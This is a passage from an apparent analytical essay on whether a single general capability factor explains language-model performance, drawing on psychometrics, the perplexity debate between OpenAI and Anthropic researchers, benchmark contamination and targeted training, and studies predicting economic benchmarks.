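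Cheng and colleagues link this difference to pretraining. Mathematics, programming and science are more common in pretraining text than the other three domains. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting it use that knowledge, which would explain the pattern. Practice in one domain could then help a model use its knowledge of another, but only if it had already gained that knowledge in pretraining.

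For premise 2, this means scores on a new task are likely to correlate with scores on the battery if people have written a lot about that kind of task. Writing a proof in the style of a Shakespeare play easily meets this condition. The correlation is less certain for work that people have written little about, such as calming a frightened animal or running a particular company's undocumented software.

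Whether gains in one subject carry over to others depends on the training method as well as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other domains. Huan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B only on mathematics, using two methods. Versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other domains, but versions trained to imitate written solutions often lost some general abilities.

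In the equations of mutualism, the couplings between abilities are the same for everyone. The experiment with Qwen3-14B suggests that for language models, the coupling between mathematics and other abilities can be positive or negative depending on the training method. A correlation among models trained by one method may therefore not hold among models trained by another. The models in both studies were small by the standards of late 2026, so the amount of transfer may differ in the largest models.

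Some indirect evidence about larger models comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which reports that the best score on the capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning at the leading laboratories. Because the index combines dozens of benchmarks, some of the gains were probably broad. But the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so improvement in those areas alone would also have raised the index considerably.

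### Pachocki's case for perplexity

If most abilities come from one process, evaluators might be able to measure that process directly instead of giving models dozens of benchmarks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He argues that AI's many techniques for particular abilities mostly harness the intelligence produced by training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. He wants developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, and to use it in shared safety standards.

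As Raschka explains, the evaluator gives the model a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The evaluator then averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If the probabilities were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, with an average of 1.07. This average is called the log-perplexity, or loss, and lower values are better. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, which means they typically gave the correct token probabilities of 40 and 47 per cent, respectively.

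A detailed Chinese-language account of the dispute, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), summarises Pachocki's reasons. One number reflects a broad range of abilities. It does not reach a ceiling as easily as a benchmark, and it may give early warning of abilities nobody has yet tested for. Developers can also measure it before they start reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks.

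Another argument for perplexity bears on the original objection, that nobody has a register of tasks or an agreed way to weight them. An archive of text can serve as a register for the task of predicting text, and an evaluator can draw passages from it at random, as an examiner draws words from a dictionary. The archive also supplies weights, because in the model of Michaud and colleagues a missing skill adds to the loss in proportion to how often predicting the text requires it. These weights may not match what users care about, but they are not an arbitrary choice by a committee.

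The indifference of the indicator also seems to hold for the choice of text. OpenAI measured perplexity only on its own code, and critics objected that this favours recent models, which developers train more heavily on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested models on nine collections of text grouped into web pages, code and miscellaneous material. Perplexities on the three groups correlated strongly, and the choice of group did not change the main result. Perplexities on single collections did not always correlate as strongly.

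Anthropic's figures also show that perplexity can track capability closely. Seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased, have losses from 0.250 down to 0.225 and scores from 169.9 up to 186.3 on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. In 机器之心's figures, lower loss correlates with higher capability at 0.95. With only seven models, the confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 0.99, and part of the correlation arises because both measures improved over time. Even so, few single benchmarks would be likely to track capability more closely.

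### Kaplan's pairs of models

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength, but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The table gives some figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index. Each company measured loss on its own text and in its own units, so losses can be compared only within a company.

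| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

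Among the first four OpenAI models in the table, lower loss correlates with capability at −0.08, so loss is useless for ranking them. Adding GPT-6.2 Astra raises the correlation to 0.88. Astra is far ahead of the others on both measures, so it alone makes loss look like a good indicator across the whole group.

Loss and capability also began improving faster at different times. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely after pretraining. The capabilities index was accelerating over those years. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026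 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, the three researchers' organisation, METR, found no comparable acceleration in the index. Neither scale has natural units, so the size of the mismatch means little, but the difference in timing is hard to reconcile with a single process driving both.

Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity does not explain, using data on 19 open-weight reasoning models. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. An equation using only perplexity and release date accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in their capability scores. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. About half the progress (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent) therefore came from something other than better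 prediction of text. Ivanov cautions that this result may not apply to the leading closed models.

Kaplan's examples count against using perplexity alone, but a weaker form of Pachocki's case still holds. Perplexity tracks a large part of what makes models capable, and according to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements.

### Why the indicator fails when training changes

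A good indicator can stop working even though the test stays the same. Suppose a model's capability is P + R, where P comes from pretraining and R from reinforcement learning, and that perplexity measures P perfectly but does not measure R at all. The correlation between perplexity and capability then depends on how P and R vary across models. The spreads in the table are standard deviations, and the last column gives the loading of perplexity, counted as positive when lower perplexity goes with higher capability.

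| How the models differ | Spread of P | Spread of R | Correlation of P and R | Loading of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in pretraining | 1 | 0 | none | 1.00 |
| In both, rising in step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| In both, independently | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Mostly in reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| More of one, less of the other | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.00 |

Perplexity looks like a perfect measure of general capability as long as every laboratory trains its models in much the same way. It also looks perfect if laboratories increase reinforcement learning in step with pretraining, and an evaluator with data only from such a period could not tell that perplexity misses half of what matters. The failure becomes visible when reinforcement learning increases without a matching increase in pretraining, as it did when OpenAI built o1 and o3 without much change in loss. Faisal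 (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. This is true in the small model as long as R is never negative.

The last row represents laboratories that replace pretraining with reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects a limit on loss to encourage this. Laboratories could start from smaller pretrained models and train them much harder afterwards. The limit would then weaken the correlation that made loss seem worth limiting. Kaplan also considers this approach riskier, because intensive reinforcement learning can magnify the effect of a badly designed reward.

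Developers could also make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how they end pretraining or adding other objectives to it. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that actually occur, yet it could be as capable as any other. Customers do not pay for low perplexity, so a company would lose little by raising it.

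More kinds of text would not fix the problem. Ivanov's web pages, code and miscellaneous passages differ in content, but they all test only next-token prediction, and none of them captures what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan instead proposes combining a capability index, measured after all training, with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The index would include gains from both stages of training, and a company could lower it only by making its product worse or lying about the results. It would still miss gains in kinds of ability that its benchmarks do not test.

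## Changing populations and tests that are trained for

Perplexity stopped tracking capability when laboratories changed how they trained their models, even though the test stayed the same. Any benchmark could fail in a similar way, because premise 3 holds only if the test takers come from a roughly stable population and have not practised for the tests, or have at least practised equally. Psychologists have studied both conditions in people for about a century.

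### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

A test's loading depends on the group that takes it. Spearman illustrated this with data from Abelson, who gave the same 12 tests to 78 ordinary children and to 22 whom the schools of the day classed as "defective". The average correlation between tests, corrected for measurement error, was 0.466 in the first group and 0.782 in the second. The correlation between spotting absurdities and grip strength was 0.34 among the ordinary children and 0.79 among the others.

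Other comparisons pointed the same way. A sentence-completion test correlated with g at 0.88 among schoolchildren, but a similar test correlated at only 0.53 among university students. Spearman proposed as a general rule that g matters less in groups that have more of it. He compared this to a ship that makes 15 knots on a moderate amount of coal. A certain amount of extra coal adds five knots, but twice that amount adds far less than ten. Economists call this pattern the law of diminishing returns, and psychologists now use the same name for Spearman's rule.

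The rule would make the measurement of g only slightly less accurate. The combined score on ten tests that correlate with one another at 0.782 has a correlation of 0.99 with g, and if the tests correlate at 0.466, the figure is still 0.95. The rule would make predictions of performance on another test much less accurate. If all the tests had equal loadings, g would account for 78 per cent of the variance in one further test in Abelson's smaller group, but only 47 per cent in the larger one.

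Spearman had doubts about the explanation. He expected people's specific abilities to diverge with age, which would lower the correlations among adults. The students were also a selected group, because universities had turned away the weakest candidates. He questioned whether these facts could explain the whole difference.

Selection can certainly explain a lot. If a test has a loading of L in the full population, and selection reduces the variance of g to a fraction v of what it was, the new loading is

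L√v / √(L²v + 1 − L²).

Keeping only the top half of a normal distribution of general ability reduces its variance to 0.36 of its former value. Each remaining person's ability is unchanged, but a test's loading of 0.8 falls to 0.63, and the correlation between two such tests falls from 0.64 to 0.39.

### Later studies of people

Most later research supports Spearman's rule about ability. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies spanning a hundred years and found that correlations and loadings fall as ability rises. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a review of 51 studies with 264,300 participants, mostly supported this. So did *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), which analysed the Wechsler scores of 4,129 Germans and found the largest effects in young adults. Spearman's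 idea about age has less support. Blum and Holling found that correlations increase with age, and the 2022 review found no support for a decline during childhood.

The effect of ability is usually much smaller than in Abelson's data. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their scores on a verbal reasoning test. The first component of seven other tests accounted for 43.6 per cent of the variance among low scorers and 36.2 per cent among high scorers. Those shares correspond to average correlations between the tests of about 0.34 and 0.26.

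An effect of that size is easy to miss and easy to produce by accident. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, found a difference in the expected direction among British twins at ages seven, nine and ten, but it was mostly not significant. Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, simulated data with no diminishing returns. One simulation left out the most able people, and another used more easy questions than hard ones. Their statistical method could not clearly distinguish these data from data with a real effect.

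Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed that illness, low motivation or confusion about the language could also create the pattern. Someone who is ill does badly on every test, which makes the tests correlate among low scorers. Similarly, a language model that cannot keep to the required answer format will fail multiple-choice benchmarks on every subject. A few such models in a sample would raise all the correlations, and dropping them would make ability look more varied among the rest.

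In people, the law probably describes a real but modest effect. The evidence for language models is weaker, because the decline in the first component in Krakauer's data is based on a handful of models per period.

### Abilities that every model has or lacks

People's abilities change slowly from one generation to the next, while developers replace their models every few months. Lexin Zhou and the other researchers on the ADeLe Team, who devised the 18 scales of demand, argue that this makes factor analysis unreliable for AI. A capability that most models of a generation have, or that most of them lack, explains none of the differences between them, so no factor represents it. The team thinks that changing populations are one reason why some studies of language models have found one factor and others have found two or three.

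The argument can be made exact for an ability that a model either has or lacks. If a share p of models has the ability, its variance is p(1 − p). Even if the ability depends entirely on the general factor, so that exactly the models with the highest general level have it, its loading depends on p.

| Share of models with the ability | Variance | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | undefined |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.27 |
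| 10% | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| All | 0 | undefined |

As models improve, the same test moves from the top of the table to the bottom, starting as a useless indicator, becoming a good one and then becoming useless again. Spearman also noticed that a test's usefulness depends on who takes it. In an experiment by Hamid, 55 of 74 moderately novel tests were good indicators, compared with 4 of 24 very novel ones. Spearman attributed the difference to the people Hamid had tested, and expected harder tests to work better with more capable people.

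Language models could have only one to three capabilities and still be jagged, meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find similarly difficult. The ADeLe Team also call these two beliefs inconsistent, but their own argument about variance shows why they are compatible. Factor analysis counts the ways in which models differ from one another. If every model is good at law examinations and bad at the same simple puzzles, all the models are jagged in the same way, and a factor analysis would not detect it.

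ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, shows how fast a benchmark can move through the table. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all its environments and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By November, on the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

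In March, the differences between frontier models' ARC-AGI-3 scores were mostly noise, so correlating them with scores on other benchmarks could not have shown whether the test required a separate ability or was simply too hard. The speed of the later rise offers some evidence. On the curve that Ho and colleagues use for the Epoch Capabilities Index, going from 1 to 79 per cent requires the product of capability and slope to grow by 5.9. They estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units of capability a year, or about 0.37 in eight months, so the benchmark's slope would have to be 16. At that rate of progress, scores on such a steep benchmark would go from 10 to 90 per cent in half a year. Either general progress in 2026 was much faster than that estimate, or part of the gain was specific to tasks like these.

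The evaluator in March did have one reliable piece of information, the scores themselves. A score near zero directly shows that an ability is missing, if somebody has thought to test for it. So evaluators need to look at average scores as well as correlations.

### Dimensions that a benchmark suite misses

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, tries to estimate how much a suite of benchmarks misses. Wang first counts the suite's effective dimensions. For k benchmarks whose squared correlations average q, the count is

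d = k / (1 + (k − 1)q).

It equals 1 if all the benchmarks correlate perfectly and k if none of them correlate. Wang computed it for all the models on each of three leaderboards and again for the top half, and found many more dimensions in the top half. The last column below shows what to expect from selection alone, assuming normally distributed scores and equal correlations between all the benchmarks in a suite.

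| Suite | Benchmarks | All models | Top half | Top half, from selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| Versions 1 and 2 combined | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 | 4.5 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 | 5.2 |

Cutting the sample in half is therefore enough to explain the increase. These counts are not evidence that strong models have a more complicated structure of ability than weak ones. The lower correlations still matter to someone choosing among strong models, whatever caused them.

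Wang also took the 148 models in the top half of the combined suite and extracted a first component from the six older benchmarks and another from the six newer ones. The two components correlated at only 0.27. If a single factor ran through all 12 benchmarks, the correlation would have been about 0.79 even after this selection. The newer set's first component correlated more strongly, at 0.65, with the older set's second component. So the two sets seem to weight different abilities, and an evaluator could not have substituted one for the other when testing these models.

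Wang also estimates a 38 to 49 per cent chance that the two leading models would change places if hidden abilities counted. This figure follows largely from Wang's assumptions. The formula treats the hidden abilities as independent of the visible ones, which amounts to denying premise 2. The two models also start only 0.07 standardized units apart, so adding a large independent quantity to each makes either order almost equally likely.

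The paper is inconsistent about whether its estimate is cautious. One proposition states that the swap rate is lowest when hidden variation is spread evenly in all directions, so any other pattern would make rankings less reliable. But when Wang simulated several patterns in an appendix, an even spread gave the highest rate, 0.784. The rate was 0.305 when the variation followed the pattern in real benchmark scores, and zero when it all lay in one direction. The simulations support the psychometric reply, because the more abilities have in common, the less often a hidden part overturns the ranking.

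### Practice and coaching in people

The second condition concerns practice. People who take an intelligence test twice usually do better the second time. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, the average gain is 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations, or about six IQ points, if the second test is identical to the first, and 0.22 to 0.23 standard deviations if it is an alternate form. The gains are still noticeable after several years and grow with further retests until they level off.

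*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three possible causes of faster responses on a retest. The ability may have grown, influences unrelated to the ability may interfere less, or people may have learned skills and strategies that help only on that test. The difference matters to an evaluator because only growth in the ability should improve performance on unrelated tasks.

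*Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g* (te Nijenhuis and colleagues, 2007) found that retesting and coaching raise scores without raising g. Gains were larger on tests with lower g loadings, whereas a rise in g should help most on tests with high loadings.

This pattern is good evidence that most of the gain is specific, but it does not prove that g stayed the same. Suppose that practice raises g by 0.2 and also teaches tricks worth 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The total gains are 0.26, 0.42 and 0.58, which correlate at −1 with the loadings even though g has risen. To rule out such a rise, a researcher would need to test the same people on something they had not practised.

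School coaching that raises every pupil's score by the same amount would not change the loadings, but they can change when some test takers practise more than others.

### Training for a benchmark

Developers can prepare an AI system for a test far more thoroughly than any pupil can prepare. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that developers can work out the abstract form of a problem and write the solution into a program, much as Evans did in the 1960s with his ANALOGY program. The score then reflects the programmer's intelligence. Developers of language models rarely write solutions by hand, but they can train a model on thousands of problems that resemble the test.

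Developers may also train a model for a test without meaning to. Contamination occurs when a model's training text contains the test's questions and answers. If a model has memorized a share c of the answers and can solve a share p of the remaining questions, its score is c + (1 − c)p. Suppose two models would score 40 and 80 per cent without memorized answers. If every model has memorized a quarter of the answers, these two score 55 and 85, but the test's correlations with other tests stay the same because the change is linear. If only the weaker model has memorized answers, and it has memorized 70 per cent of them, it scores 82 and overtakes the stronger model's 80.

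In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) state the requirement formally as measurement invariance: test takers with the same level of the underlying trait must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. They doubt that benchmarks meet this requirement when developers have fine-tuned models on different data. MMLU, for example, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training that raised a model's law score by 20 points would raise its average over the questions in these two subjects by 17 points, while the same improvement in chemistry would raise it by three. Sühr and colleagues consider it absurd to say that training a model on legal questions increases its general intelligence.

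They also mention "benchmaxxing", the practice of gaming popular benchmarks, but do not estimate how common it is. Its effect on a loading is easy to calculate. Suppose that a benchmark has a loading of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, and that targeted training adds gains with a standard deviation of t, which correlate at ρ with the general factor. If the gains are otherwise unrelated to the benchmark's specific part, the new loading is

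(0.8 + ρt) / √(1 + t² + 1.6ρt).

| Who trains for the benchmark | t | ρ | New loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, equally | 0 | – | 0.80 |
| Some more than others | 0.5 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Some much more than others | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Mainly developers of weaker models | 1 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| Mainly developers of stronger models | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

Two benchmarks that met Spearman's proviso of equal loadings last year no longer do if developers have since trained for only one of them. The benchmark's content has not changed, so an evaluator cannot tell from it that the old loading is out of date. In the last row, the loading barely changes because the leading laboratories also do the most targeted training. Such a benchmark still ranks models well, but its scores overstate what the models can do on other tasks, and its loading will drop if weaker laboratories begin to catch up in targeted training.

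Adding benchmarks helps only if developers target them independently. If the same laboratories train for all the popular benchmarks, their effort becomes a second factor that the benchmarks share. If that factor contributes as much variance to each benchmark as the general factor does, the total score cannot correlate with the general factor above 0.71, however many popular benchmarks the evaluator adds.

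Preparation can also involve the way a test is run. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra on the standard setup with 79 per cent, but comparing that score with Astra's 100 per cent would reverse their order.

### Fresh and secret items

A defender of the reply can propose that evaluators use new or secret questions. This solves the problem of memorized answers, since a model can't have memorized questions that didn't exist when it was trained, but it works less well against targeted training. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports that people who retake a test often improve almost as much on an alternate form that differs only on the surface as on the identical test. They must therefore have learned mostly a method for that kind of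 question. Similarly, a developer who has trained a model on ten thousand problems like those in a secret test has little need to see the test.

Sühr and colleagues describe experiments in which Recht and others rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks. The image classifiers kept their ranking on the new test sets, although their accuracy changed considerably. But other researchers have found cases where results on old and new test sets were unrelated or inversely related. Sühr and colleagues report that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which language models from competing companies are not.

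As another remedy, they suggest giving every model the same extra training on the test task before testing it. This moves all the models towards the first row of the table, as when a school coaches all its pupils. However, it requires access to the models' parameters or the developers' cooperation. The test also then measures what a model can do after some training rather than what it can do now.

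A more thorough solution is to keep inventing new kinds of task, so that nobody has had time to train for them. Wang instead recommends a permanent core of four benchmarks, with the others rotating. A permanent core makes results comparable over time but gives developers a fixed target. Wang acknowledges that redundant benchmarks protect against models overfitted to one of them.

New kinds of task bring back the problem of changing populations. If a task is too hard, all the models score near zero, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 in March, and the task cannot rank them. Evaluators also can't estimate a new task's loading precisely until many models have taken it. By then developers know about the task too, and its loading may already have changed.

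Spearman's "hotchpot" partly solves this problem, because pooling many different tests does not require knowing the loading of each. An evaluator could write dozens of different tasks, use each once and add up the scores. A large enough pool makes up for low loadings, as long as the parts of the scores specific to each task are independent. The evaluator would need a new set of tasks for every round of testing, and would still have to include some of the same tasks or models in successive rounds to compare them.

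## From a general score to a particular task

Suppose an evaluator overcomes these difficulties and obtains an accurate general score for every model. Premise 4, that this score is what the evaluator wanted to know, is true only for some decisions. A magazine that ranks models wants to know which are generally more able, so the indifference of the indicator helps it. A law firm wants to know how well a model will summarise its contracts, and a hospital wants to know whether a model misreads fewer than one discharge letter in a hundred. A general score does not contain that information.

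### Ranks, forecasts and pass marks

The five invented test takers who sat arithmetic, vocabulary and map reading show why. Their general levels rise in equal steps from A to E, so the general ranking, from highest to lowest, is E, D, C, B, A. A large enough battery of other tests, on any subjects, would recover this ranking as long as they all measured g to some degree.

To forecast someone's map-reading score, an examiner needs more than the general level. The forecast is

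average score + loading × standard deviation of the scores × general level,

where the general level is in standard deviations above or below the mean. The map-reading scores have an average of 50, a standard deviation of 11.3 and a loading of 0.75. Each step up the ranking therefore adds six points, and the forecasts for A to E are 38, 44, 50, 56 and 62. But the average, the standard deviation and the loading all come from people who have already taken the map-reading test. For a task nobody has tried, the examiner has none of them, however accurately the battery measures g.

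Suppose a hiking club accepts guides who score at least 50. D's forecast of 56 has a typical error of 7.5 points because of the specific variance, so D has about a 79 per cent chance of passing. D actually scored 48 and failed, while C, with a forecast of 50, scored 62 and passed. Nobody would pass if the club raised its pass mark to 70, and everybody would if it lowered the mark to 30, but the general ranking would stay the same.

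The general factor also has no natural unit. Designers of IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 by convention, so a person with an IQ of 150 does not have 50 per cent more of anything than a person with an IQ of 100. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that measures of AI capability have the same problem. To tell whether progress is speeding up, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of heating, and Lewis thinks no existing measure provides one. This problem is serious for claims about the speed of progress, but much less so for rankings, which need only the order.

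Epoch AI's curves convert its capability index into expected scores, but only for benchmarks that models have already taken. Each curve's difficulty and slope serve the same purpose as the average and standard deviation in the map-reading forecast.

### Matching the test to the outcome

An evaluator who only wants to rank models may still care about their ranking on one kind of work. Ackerman (2022), in *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, calls it "ultimately silly" to extend the indifference of the indicator to real-world assessments. Ackerman grants that Spearman's principle may hold for estimating g, but objects that Spearman named no outcome outside the tests that could be used to check the estimate. Unless the outcome is extremely broad, the best predictor will match it in breadth and content, a rule known as Brunswik symmetry. For example, a mathematics test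 and a verbal test may correlate equally with general ability, but the mathematics test will better predict who does well in science and engineering.

Spearman's arithmetic gives the same result when school subjects have their own factors. Suppose that every test and every school subject reflects g and a factor for its own kind of content. The tests load 0.7 on g and 0.5 on their content factor, and the subjects load 0.6 and 0.5. Science shares its content factor with mathematics tests, and one of the other subjects shares its factor with verbal tests. The table shows how well each predictor does, assuming the examiner can give as many tests as necessary.

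| Predictor | Correlation with achievement in science | Correlation with the average of ten subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tests | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Verbal tests | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| g, measured perfectly | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The two kinds of test are equally good indicators of g, and they predict the ten-subject average equally well. But the mathematics tests predict science much better than the other tests do, and better than a perfect measure of g would. Spearman's principle and Ackerman's objection are compatible because they concern different outcomes.

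Ackerman's evidence from universities supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. In a study of 30 students at the University of Arizona, full Wechsler IQ correlated with grades at 0.35, while a test of word meanings, analogies and reading comprehension correlated at 0.69. With so few students, the two confidence intervals overlap. In a later sample of 335 college students, the verbal part of the Wechsler scales correlated with grades at 0.45, and the part with puzzles and block designs at 0.24. However, Spearman's principle covers only tests that correlate equally with g, and Ackerman does not show that these two parts do.

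### General ability and job performance

Defenders of g reply that it predicts outcomes outside the classroom, usually citing job performance. An employer can give the same general test to future clerks, mechanics and managers. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2024) used only studies from this century and arrived at 0.22.

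| Estimate | Share of variance in job performance | Pairs of applicants ranked correctly, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 26% | 67 |
| 0.31 | 10% | 60 |
| 0.22 | 5% | 57 |

The last column assumes that scores follow the normal curve. Guessing would rank 50 pairs correctly.

Much of the dispute is about a correction for selection. Researchers can observe job performance only among people whom an employer has hired. If employers reject the weakest applicants, the remaining employees differ less in ability, which lowers the correlation, just as selection lowers a test's loading. Earlier researchers therefore adjusted their figures upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that this adjustment was too large, because most studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had usually not chosen by the test in question. They advised against correcting such studies, and Oh, Le and Roth (2023)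 disputed this advice. A correlation of 0.31 among employees corresponds to 0.51 among applicants if the standard deviation of employees' test scores is 55 per cent of the applicants', but to 0.31 if the two groups' scores vary equally.

Even the lowest estimate gives premise 4 some support, because a general test still weakly predicts how well people do work that its designers never looked at. An employer who hires thousands of people can benefit from a weak predictor. But the correlation describes which applicants tend to do better, so an employer who needs to know whether a particular surgeon is safe still has to test that surgeon's knowledge of surgery.

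### Predicting economic benchmarks

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a comparable test on language models. Artificial Analysis publishes results on academic benchmarks and on what Zhu calls economic ones, which imitate paid or practical work. Four of the benchmarks Zhu used are economic: GDPval, in which judges compare pairs of outputs on professional tasks; Terminal-Bench, in which models complete tasks on a command line; and two tests from the τ-Bench family, in which models use tools to serve simulated customers. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions.

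A snapshot from 6 July 2026 contained 548 model configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort), of which 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, because the second component's variance was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57. Unlike in Krakauer's five-benchmark battery, a second factor could have met the threshold, since the components after the first had a combined variance of 2.47.

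Zhu then predicted models' scores on each economic benchmark from their scores on the other 11, using an equation fitted to different models.

| Predictor | Share of variance explained in the held-out economic benchmark |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% |
| Plain average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% |

The plain average does about as well as Spearman's arithmetic says it should. If all the benchmarks correlate at r, the average of k of them explains a share

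kr² / (1 + (k − 1)r)

of the variance in another one. With 11 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, this is 77 per cent. The exact match is partly luck, because 0.79 is a rank correlation averaged over all pairs, but it shows that the economic benchmarks behaved like ordinary members of the battery. In the ranking of any two models, 77 per cent of the variance means about 84 correct pairs in 100, and 81 per cent means about 86.

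Zhu's scoring method probably explains why the first of the three factors accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance by itself, a result that would otherwise count against a general factor. The three factors correlate strongly, but Zhu calculated each model's scores with a formula suited to uncorrelated factors, which in effect subtracts much of what the factors share. If two factors correlate at 0.7, a score calculated this way for one of them shares only 15 per cent of its variance with their sum. The plain average is therefore the fairer test of a general score.

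Three factors predict slightly better than the average when the predictions come from a linear equation, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The average predicts better with two methods based on decision trees, which divide the models into groups by cut-off scores. Those methods predicted worse than the linear ones even from the average alone, and Zhu notes that they got worse still when given three factors and only 96 models. This makes the linear result more believable, but an advantage that depends on the choice of method is weak evidence for several abilities. The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so what the average misses is not specific to economic work.

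This study gives defenders of the reply considerable support. An evaluator who had never run GDPval could have used the other benchmarks to rank models on it fairly well, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. An objector can answer that the held-out benchmark was never very new, because when Zhu held out one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, as did Terminal-Bench Hard, a close relative of one of the four. Zhu says holding out all four at once would have been a sharper test. Some of the 77 per cent also reflects progress over time, since release timing and size already explain 46 per cent.

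These figures describe relative standing, because Zhu standardized every benchmark to a mean of zero and standard deviation of one. If every model had completed a tenth as many of the banking tasks, the standardized scores would have been identical, and the average would have explained the same share of the variance. A bank could use the result to choose between two models, but not to decide whether either was good enough to serve its customers.

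### Rating the demands of tasks

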